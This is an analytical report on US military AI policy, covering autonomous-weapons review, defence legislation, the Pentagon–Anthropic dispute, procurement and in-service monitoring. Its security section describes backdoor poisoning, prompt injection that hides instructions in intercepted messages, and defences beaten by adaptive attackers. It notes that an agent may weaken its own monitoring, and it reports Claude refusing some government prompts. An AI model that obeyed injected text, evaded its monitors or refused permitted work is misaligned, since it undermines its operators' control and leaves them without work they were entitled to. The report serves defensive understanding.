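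Outsiders can't judge how well the review process works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. By early 2023 the department was refusing to discuss specific weapons, so the public record doesn't show whether the review has since stopped a dangerous design or approved several.

### Legal review

The services must have lawyers check any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they plan to buy or modify against domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Among other things, that law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

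A weapons review mainly concerns the weapon itself. For instance, lawyers would reject a missile that nobody could direct at a specific military target. Approval doesn't make every later attack lawful, because the commander still has to apply the law to the people and buildings present.

Learned software makes this division harder to maintain. A weapon that reliably tells tanks from lorries in open desert may be unable to do so in a town, so its lawfulness depends partly on where the commander sends it. The lawyers need test results for each setting and should state in their opinion which settings the results cover. An update that changes how the weapon recognises targets may also call for a new opinion, even if the missile and launcher are unchanged.

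### Human judgment without approval of each strike

The US directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Just Security contrasts with constant control of the weapon. US policy does not require a human to approve every strike.

Human judgment can therefore come before the weapon is switched on. A ship's captain might consider what an interceptor could hit, then activate it for 20 minutes in a stretch of sea without civilian traffic. The weapon would choose its own targets, but within limits a person had set for that place and time. A commander who released a drone to hunt tanks across a province for two days would have exercised far less judgment over each attack. The directive doesn't expressly ban this either, though senior officials would have to approve the drone and find the level of judgment "appropriate".

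The Pentagon has never precisely defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. That is a fair reason not to set one rule for both a missile defence battery and a drone that hunts for targets. But it also means that someone reading an approval needs to know what the commander was expected to decide, with what information, and when, because the word "appropriate" doesn't specify any of this.

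### The overdue revision and the dispute over scope

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. In early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version, though the department may have issued a revision without releasing it. Work on other parts of the autonomous-weapons effort has continued. The organisers of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command set themselves a deadline of 4 December to send implementation guidance to the armed forces, according to Vincent.

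A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short timetable, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported. He warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw access to bases. An enemy might also manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident. He asked Defense Secretary Hegseth to reply by 26 June.

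Analysts disagree about what the revision should cover. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software agent that can select and engage targets, whether it runs inside a munition or commands munitions from elsewhere. It argues that people still apply the existing test to the drone, even though the test concerns the human's role rather than the hardware. CSIS cites Ukraine, which uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and coordinates them through software called Delta. If such software starts choosing targets, a review of each drone would not examine what makes the decision. CSIS also wants US forces to experiment with more autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from its own use.

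The analysis in Just Security favours clarifying the directive's definitions without changing its structure. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt the individual tanks or whether the operator's selection ended when the formation broke up. It does already exclude general classes such as "any armoured vehicle", and its text is clearer on this point than the analysis suggests.

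A narrow version of the CSIS proposal would require only a small change. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes a weapon and the related equipment it needs to operate. That definition arguably already covers software that picks targets and orders strikes without an operator, and one added sentence could remove the doubt. But CSIS also describes its proposal as covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include an intelligence summariser, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't seriously review every such tool.

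Just Security also raises the problem of weapons that can do more than their users allow. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out an entire mission, but the company says an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive partly deals with this, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior review, and commanders may not switch an exempt weapon to an unapproved use. The weak point is the exemption, which depends on how the Pentagon intends the weapon to function, when a software setting may be all that separates that use from an unapproved one.

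Neither proposal covers a case in which a person approves a computer's list of 200 targets in a few minutes. The operator has formally selected every target, so no autonomous weapon is involved under either definition.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which a defense secretary could not rewrite or waive alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its draft of the 2027 defence act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would put the existing review process into statute and, as the Arms Control Association reports, require that autonomous weapons and military AI systems:

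- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or stop them
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

Some of these requirements would be hard to meet. A drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed can't return to manual control, so it would need a different fail-safe, such as breaking off the attack. Records of targeting "logic" would also be incomplete, because a learned model can log the image, the software version and its confidence score, but engineers can't tell from these why it identified a tank. The log would still help an investigator find out whether the model, the operator or outdated intelligence caused a wrongful strike.

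The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons. Most of the text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a provision that Senator Mark Kelly promoted, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The phrase adds little without the requirements for supervision and stopping, because someone can be held responsible after an attack without having had control during it.

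The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The 2024 framework's nuclear safeguard ended in June, and a statute would give firmer protection than a memorandum that the next president can rescind. But the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, and a ban on the launch decision does not by itself cover software that interprets radar warnings. If such software falsely reported incoming missiles, a president could come under pressure to launch, even though the decision would formally remain human.

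The full House had passed its own bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages, which was not yet law. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including temporary government funding.

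The research and testing title of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, but none on human judgment in weapons or on nuclear launch. Negotiators may not have dropped the Senate provisions, since Congress often puts AI rules elsewhere in these bills, as it did with Section 1533 of the 2026 act. The provisions remain proposals until a bill containing them becomes law.

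### Whether human approval controls the risk

The Senate draft and the directive both rely heavily on people to supervise or stop a weapon. The use of the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq tested that reliance. A Patriot battery tracks and classifies objects in the air, and can fire automatically when an attack comes too fast for its crew to respond.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the jet's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They also lacked some of their communications equipment,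 so they had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

People were supervising in both cases. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had little time and little information beyond the machine's classification. In the F/A-18 case, the officer's order had an unexpected effect. A modern battery defending a base under the same kind of attack would normally be exempt from the senior review, so the directive relies mostly on testing and training to control a type of weapon that has already killed friendly aircrew.

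The 2023 directive also extended that exemption to networked defences whose weapons are not at the site they protect. Breaking Defense reads this as allowing a weapon to keep firing after its remote operator has lost the connection. The directive doesn't expressly address a lost connection, but it defines supervised weapons by the operator's ability to intervene, which a disconnected operator can't do. The revision would be a good place to specify what the weapon must do when the connection is lost.

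Human approval reduces risk only if the operator rejects wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The hypothetical program in the earlier example marked 95 military and 495 civilian vehicles, so about 16% of its marks were right. An operator who approves 95% of everything leaves that share at 16%. An operator who approves 95% of the correct marks but only 8% of the false ones raises it to about 70%. Both operators comply with a rule that requires human approval of every target.

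To check marks usefully, an operator first needs enough time. If a proper look at a mark takes 20 seconds, one person can check 180 an hour. When a passing convoy produces 60 marks in ten minutes, that person can check only 30. The design has to settle what happens to the other 30. If unchecked marks lapse, the unit may miss targets. If the system proceeds unless someone objects, it treats marks that nobody had time to check as approved.

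The operator also needs information that the program didn't produce, such as the original video, a second sensor or the positions of friendly units. An operator who sees only a box and a confidence score can easily repeat the program's mistake. Explanations can help, but they are weak corroboration if the same faulty model generates them.

Authority means that the operator may refuse without asking permission or fearing punishment for a missed target, and that the controls do what the operator thinks they do. The display should show plainly whether the weapon is waiting for approval or will fire by itself. To test all of this in exercises, trainers can plant false targets, shorten the deadline, cut the data link and record how often operators stop a wrongful attack. These tests are useful because experiments with cadets show that people may follow bad advice and ignore good advice.

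Some weapons act too fast for a person to usefully approve each shot. If an interceptor has four seconds to stop a missile, an approval button mostly adds delay, and the operator will trust the system and press it. The useful decisions come earlier, when a commander chooses where the interceptor may fire, at what kinds of object and for how long, and checks that no friendly aircraft are due to fly through the area.

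## Protecting systems from attackers and from dependence on suppliers

An official who approves a system assumes that soldiers will use the version the testers examined and that it will keep working. An opponent can undermine these assumptions by corrupting the system, deceiving it or stealing a copy to study. A supplier can undermine them without hostile intent by changing the model, withdrawing it or refusing certain uses.

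### Attacks and safeguards

In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered examples into the training data before the system is built. Some poisoning only lowers accuracy, which testers will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. If someone had labelled every vehicle with a certain roof marking as a tractor in the training data, the hypothetical vehicle-marking program could pass all its tests and then overlook any enemy vehicle with that marking.

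Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In this experiment, then, a larger training set didn't dilute the poison. But the backdoor was crude and frontier models are much larger, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leave one army's units out of its summaries.

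The safeguards against tampering with training data are to record where the data came from, limit who can add or label it, and test the model on data from a source the attacker could not reach. An agency that buys a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it relies on the supplier's precautions and on limiting what the model can do if those precautions fail.

In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text a language model processes. This can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. For example, if a model were used to summarise intercepted messages, a sender could plant a sentence instructing it to leave certain units out of its report. An agent is more exposed than a summariser because it can act on the text it processes, such as by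 sending a file to someone.

Developers have tried training models to ignore such instructions, or filtering the instructions out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, attackers' success rates were near zero. An agency should therefore discount any figure from a test in which the attacker did not adapt. Filters are still worth having against careless attackers, but tight permissions and human approval of irreversible steps are more dependable, as they are for agents generally.

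An attacker can mislead a system through its sensors without altering its software. Paint and decoys can fool a camera, and a false radio signal can make a drone miscalculate its position. A second sensor helps most when it relies on different physics. A net that hides a tank from two ordinary cameras may not hide its engine's heat from a thermal camera, so the enemy has to build a better disguise. The system can also compare its inputs and warn the operator when they conflict, such as when the satellite position does not match the view of the ground.

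A thief can steal a model by copying its file, or imitate it by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. Even a thief who has no other use for the model can test disguises against the copy on a private computer to find ones that fool it. The thief may also be able to extract parts of the training data. Agencies can encrypt the file, restrict and log access, and limit the number of queries. These measures are weaker on a drone that may crash behind enemy lines, so its designers should expect the enemy to recover the model eventually and have a replacement ready.

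Tampering means altering the model, or the software around it, after the developers have finished. Some file formats allow executable code in a model file, so loading the file can run an attacker's program. The usual safeguard is a digital signature, which lets a computer confirm before loading that nobody has changed the file since an authorised person signed it. A signature can't reveal a backdoor that was already there at signing. It also relies on sound cryptography, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some widely used algorithms.

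### Sections 1512 and 1513, and the Pentagon's guide

Congress dealt with many of these attacks in the 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover the whole life of a system, including testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training. The section lists seven threats: malicious model files, model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. The list omits data poisoning and deceptive sensor inputs, but it is open-ended, and the policy must also protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

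The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to assess the risks of AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from companies based in foreign countries of concern.

Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework is to become part of existing purchasing rules and of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a programme that checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* said that a first status report to Congress was due in mid-June and that the deadline had passed, but it did not establish whether the report had arrived. In early December, there was no apparent public record of the report's delivery or of a finished framework. Since the report was for Congress,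 the Pentagon may have delivered it on time without any public notice.

DoD (2025), an older guide that the Department of Defense issued in July 2025, has more detail. It covers any AI system operated by the department or by a contractor on its behalf, and matches known attacks to safeguards at each stage of a system's life. It relies heavily on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE.

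The guide is mostly advice. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk and picks the safeguards it considers "appropriate and feasible", but every system needs a security assessment and an official's authorisation. A system's owners must record any departure from the standard safeguards in its security plan, so that the official can see it, and then track and close any remaining risk. The guide doesn't apply to systems already in operation, though units should follow it when they update those systems and at annual reviews. Older systems may therefore have the weakest protection until their next update or review.

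The DoD advises owners to check periodically whether an AI system's outputs have become more sensitive than first assumed. For example, a model that reads thousands of routine delivery schedules might reveal where an operation is about to start, even though none of the schedules is secret. Ordinary software also has this risk, but to a lesser degree.

### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure that neither companies nor enemies can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

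The clause concerns what a company is able to do, so a promise is not enough to satisfy it. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if that breaches the contract. The contract can make a shutdown expensive, but it can't keep the model running during an operation. An agency would meet the requirement more convincingly by holding a copy of the model on computers it controls, though it would still need to know whether a cloud company could shut those computers down.

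The ban on unapproved changes helps testers, since a supplier can't quietly replace the model an official has accepted. But it could delay an urgent security fix, and the memorandum doesn't define "materially". The clause also doesn't help an agency whose supplier goes bankrupt or declines to sell it the next version.

NSPM-11 also directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, as far as the law allows. This covers subcontractors too. Agencies may terminate for default, which blames the supplier, or for convenience, which does not. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.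 The text is broader, since the policies range from reliability to ideological bias. The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern.

Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers when a relationship is necessary for national security, such as for testing, sharing threat intelligence or meeting an operational need. Each waiver lasts at most a year and requires extra oversight and measures to reduce the risk. The agency head must personally report it to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require publication.

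Agencies can also protect themselves by using several suppliers. They had until 3 October 2026 to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly take on advanced models from more than one company. A spare model reduces dependence on one supplier only if someone has tested it for the same job. If a task requires 299 trials without a failure, keeping two models ready takes 598, and each new version of either adds another 299.

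### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The supplier clause followed a dispute that began the previous autumn. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that directly links the clause to the dispute.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. During talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*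 (2026), which quotes both sides' correspondence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one.

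The Pentagon held that the law, not a contractor's terms of service, should set the limits on military operations. Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a four-page risk memo that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war. He added that the company wanted an approval role in operations and had questioned the use of Claude in one of them. He later explained that the approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to its limits. A commander under attack could hardly work that way. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael cited.

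On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are in tension, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

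Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In California, it contested the wider bans and the designation made under an older procurement law. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the Pentagon's notice under the other law, which dates from 2018. In April, that court declined to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

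### Two courts, two rulings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law about sabotage by an adversary. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

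Lin based much of her ruling on how the software works. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what users typed. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before approving. The government eventually dropped its claim about a remote shutdown and argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Lin found nothing in the record to support that fear. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

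The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk under the 2018 law (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It accepted that there was a serious possibility that an over-restricted model might stop unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to retaliate for the company's views on regulation.

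Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Because the courts applied different laws, both decisions can stand for now. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, the order to contractors to cut all ties, and one designation. The other designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors run for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026)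 predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case.

The government has acted inconsistently. Fudan University cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, for its ability to find software flaws.

The evidence favours Anthropic on the question of a remote off switch, but the concern about refusals is more substantial. Lin examined one case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some prompts. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. That shows the problem can be fixed, but a headquarters in the middle of a battle may not have time to wait. An agency can measure the risk beforehand by running its own tasks on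 the model and counting the refusals, as it would have to with any supplier's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so unpredictability alone can't explain why it singled out Anthropic.

The contract terms are a separate issue from the off switch. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A buyer can reasonably refuse such terms and go elsewhere, as Lin's ruling allows. But a supplier's agreement to "all lawful uses" does not make its model reliable enough for a weapon. If the supplier knows of failures that make a use dangerous, the officials who review autonomous weapons need that information whether or not the contract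 prohibits the use.

### What government can learn from developers

Developers know things about their models that buyers can't easily discover, such as what the training data contained and which problems appeared in internal use. The government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements to get some of this information.

An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Government testers assess the models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. Early drafts contained a longer and stricter review, according to Fudan University.

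If a new model can find flaws in software that the armed forces use, early government access lets defenders start repairing them before an enemy has the same tool. Thirty days is a short time for that work, and a developer can decline to take part.

NSPM-11 adds partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft. The White House wants agencies to use these partnerships to share threat intelligence, help vet staff, strengthen data-centre security and carry out joint red-team exercises. Both sides benefit, because a stolen commercial model may be one that a military headquarters also uses.

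The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors must check against.

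Outside auditors could find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed or played down. The auditors' value to the armed forces depends on how much access they get, who pays them, and whether the Pentagon sees their full findings. A certificate that a company has good controls would be less useful to the Pentagon than a list of the failures the company's safety team found in the model it is selling.

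### Closed, downloadable and government-built models

The kind of model an agency chooses partly determines how much it depends on a supplier. The developer of a closed model controls the weights (the internal values produced by training) and sells access or supplies copies under restrictions. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A government-built model comes from the state's own staff or a contractor working to the state's design.

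| | Closed | Downloadable | Government-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The supplier can withdraw it, unless the agency runs its own copy | Nobody can withdraw a copy, and opponents can get one too | The agency decides who has it |
| Control | The supplier trains the model and sets the terms | The agency can retrain the model, within any licence terms | The agency chooses the data and the training |
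| Secrecy | Prompts may reach the supplier's servers; the weights stay hidden | Prompts stay in-house; opponents can study the same weights | Prompts and weights stay in-house unless someone steals them |
| Patching | The supplier issues a new version, which the agency must test | The agency must find or make fixes, and old copies stay in use | The agency needs its own experts for as long as it uses the model |

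How an agency installs a model can matter as much as whether the model is open or closed. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, is closed, yet the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither see users' prompts nor switch the model off. The Pentagon would have been far more exposed to Anthropic if the same model had run on the company's own servers.

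A state that relies on a foreign AI supplier can lose access because of a decision by the supplier's government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 under export controls that covered all foreign users, according to reports that Fudan University cites, and Anthropic then disabled access to both models worldwide. An allied army that relied on either model would have lost it, even if its contract with the company guaranteed access.

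A downloaded copy avoids that danger but has others. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned about Chinese downloadable models, which American companies are adopting because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise. Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report called this adoption a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

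A model file does not send data to China if the agency checks it for hidden code and runs it on a computer with no outside connection. A backdoor is the harder risk, because testers can't rule out a trigger they haven't thought of. In the 2025 experiment, outsiders had to insert 250 documents into the training data, whereas a developer controls all of it. The risk of a backdoor is a good reason to keep such models out of targeting and intelligence work, but a weaker reason to ban them from uses such as booking a contractor's travel. The ban would also have to cover software suppliers further down the chain, since an agency may not know which model runs inside a product it has bought.

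Using American downloadable models reduces the worry about a hostile developer, but other risks remain. An opponent can still search the public weights for inputs that fool the model. Retraining on secret data changes the weights and may stop some of those attacks from working, though an agency would have to test whether it does.

Building a model in-house gives the state the most control. It suits narrow tools such as the hypothetical vehicle-marking program, for which the army already holds most of the useful video. It is a much less realistic way to obtain a frontier model. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion that year, according to Stanford University figures cited by GAO.

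### Thirteen AI purchases

Most agencies will therefore keep buying AI, and GAO's April 2026 review examined how they do so. The auditors studied 13 AI purchases in depth: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The purchases involved 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they do not show how common any problem is.

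Some agencies looked for an AI product, while in other cases companies offered one before the agency had written any requirement for AI. Without an earlier requirement, it is harder to judge afterwards whether the product meets the need. Agencies also chose between buying software as a product and paying for a continuing service. With a service, the agency doesn't have to run the model itself, but the supplier controls the system, even though NSPM-11 now says no company should be able to disable it.

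Officials at all the agencies interviewed reported difficulties in the same six areas:

- finding staff with enough expertise
- protecting government data and intellectual property rights
- working within slow, traditional purchasing methods
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing early and evaluating continuously
- estimating prices and total cost

Without experts, an agency can't judge a supplier's claims about its defences. If the contract lacks the right terms, the agency may also be unable to test a new version, retrieve its own data or move to another supplier at a tolerable price.

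None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from these purchases. Officials told GAO that their policies didn't require it, even though the White House's budget office had told agencies to share such knowledge through a common online library. GAO recommended that each agency require this record-keeping, and all four agreed. Until those requirements are in place, a Pentagon office that has secured testing rights from a reluctant supplier has no routine way to share the contract wording with other offices.

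## Monitoring systems in use and learning from incidents

The right to test a new version matters most once a system is in use, because its surroundings, its users and often its software begin to differ from what the testers saw. The unit using the system has to record what the system does, watch for changed conditions and decide in advance how many failures to tolerate. The unit also needs a way to stop the system or return to an earlier version, and a rule for when to test again.

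### Logs and changed conditions

A useful log holds enough to replay a case: the input, the software version, the output, the operator's response, and the time and place. Without the input, an investigator can see that the hypothetical vehicle-marking program marked a tractor, but can't check whether the next version would make the same mistake. For an agent, the log should include every command it sends to other software. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require records of the operator's actions as well as of target data and logic. An investigator could use these records to tell whether the program missed a vehicle or marked it and the operator dismissed it.

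Logging has drawbacks. Video takes up storage, and if the enemy is jamming the radio link, the records may stay on the drone until it lands. An enemy who captured the records would have a list of the program's mistakes. An AI agent may also weaken the monitoring it runs under, so its records should go to a system it cannot change.

A unit often doesn't know straight away whether an output was right. It can still compare conditions in the incoming video, such as light, altitude and terrain, with those in the tests. It can also track what share of the program's marks the operators dismiss. If they normally dismiss half and one week dismiss four-fifths, the program may have got worse, or the unit may have moved to a town with more tractors. The rise is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

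The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), the Coons-Reed bill that is the source of most of the Senate committee's text, would require reviewers to verify before a system is fielded that monitoring can identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and how the system is used. Changes in use, such as the one the casualty officers made, are the hardest to detect from inside the software.

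### An alarm rule

Suppose officials approved the hypothetical program on the understanding that it fails in 1% of uses. The unit should then expect about two failures in 200 uses. Four would not be very surprising, so the unit has to decide how many failures are too many to reasonably attribute to chance.

The Poisson distribution gives the approximate chance of seeing *k* failures when the expected number is *λ*:

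P(*k* failures) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

Here *λ* is 200 × 0.01 = 2. The chance of five or fewer failures is 98.3%, so a unit that restricts the program at six or more failures will restrict a sound program about 1.7% of the time. If the true failure rate has risen to 4%, *λ* is 8, and the unit will catch the problem about 81% of the time.

| Restrict the program at | False alarm (true rate 1%) | Catches a true rate of 2% | Catches a true rate of 4% |
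|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures in 200 | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| 6 failures in 200 | 1.7% | 21% | 81% |
| 8 failures in 200 | 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A unit that uses the marks to support strikes might choose four and accept more false alarms. At six, a unit will usually miss a doubling of the failure rate in a single batch of 200. The false-alarm rate applies to every batch, so a unit that uses a threshold of six and completes one batch a week would restrict a sound program about once every 60 weeks.

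The approximation introduces little error, since an exact calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. The assumption that failures are independent is less reliable, because a single dust storm can cause several in an afternoon. If failures always came in threes, a sound program would reach six failures about 14% of the time. One remedy is to count all the failures from one storm as a single event, and then consider whether the program should fly in storms.

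Unseen failures are worse, because they stop the rule from working without anyone noticing. If the true rate is 4% but the unit notices only one failure in four, it will see about two failures in 200 uses, just as it would with a sound program, and the alarm will almost never go off. This could easily happen with the hypothetical program, because a false mark appears on the screen but nothing marks a missed tank. The unit therefore needs people who haven't seen the program's marks to search a random sample of the video, and it should apply the rule to that sample.

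Counting failures doesn't suit every system. An interceptor that fires twice a year would take a century to reach 200 uses. Some failures are also so serious that a single one should be enough to act on, such as when a system marks an ambulance as a target and the error gets as far as a strike request.

### Stopping and rolling back

The mildest response to an alarm is to limit the system to conditions in which it still works. The next is to return to an earlier approved version, and the most severe is to withdraw the system. A commander should be able to take any of these steps without the programme office's consent, but only the official who accepted the original risk should be able to reverse them. Withdrawal can itself be dangerous. Switching off an air-defence system during an attack may lead to more deaths than its errors would, so the plan has to state what will replace the system.

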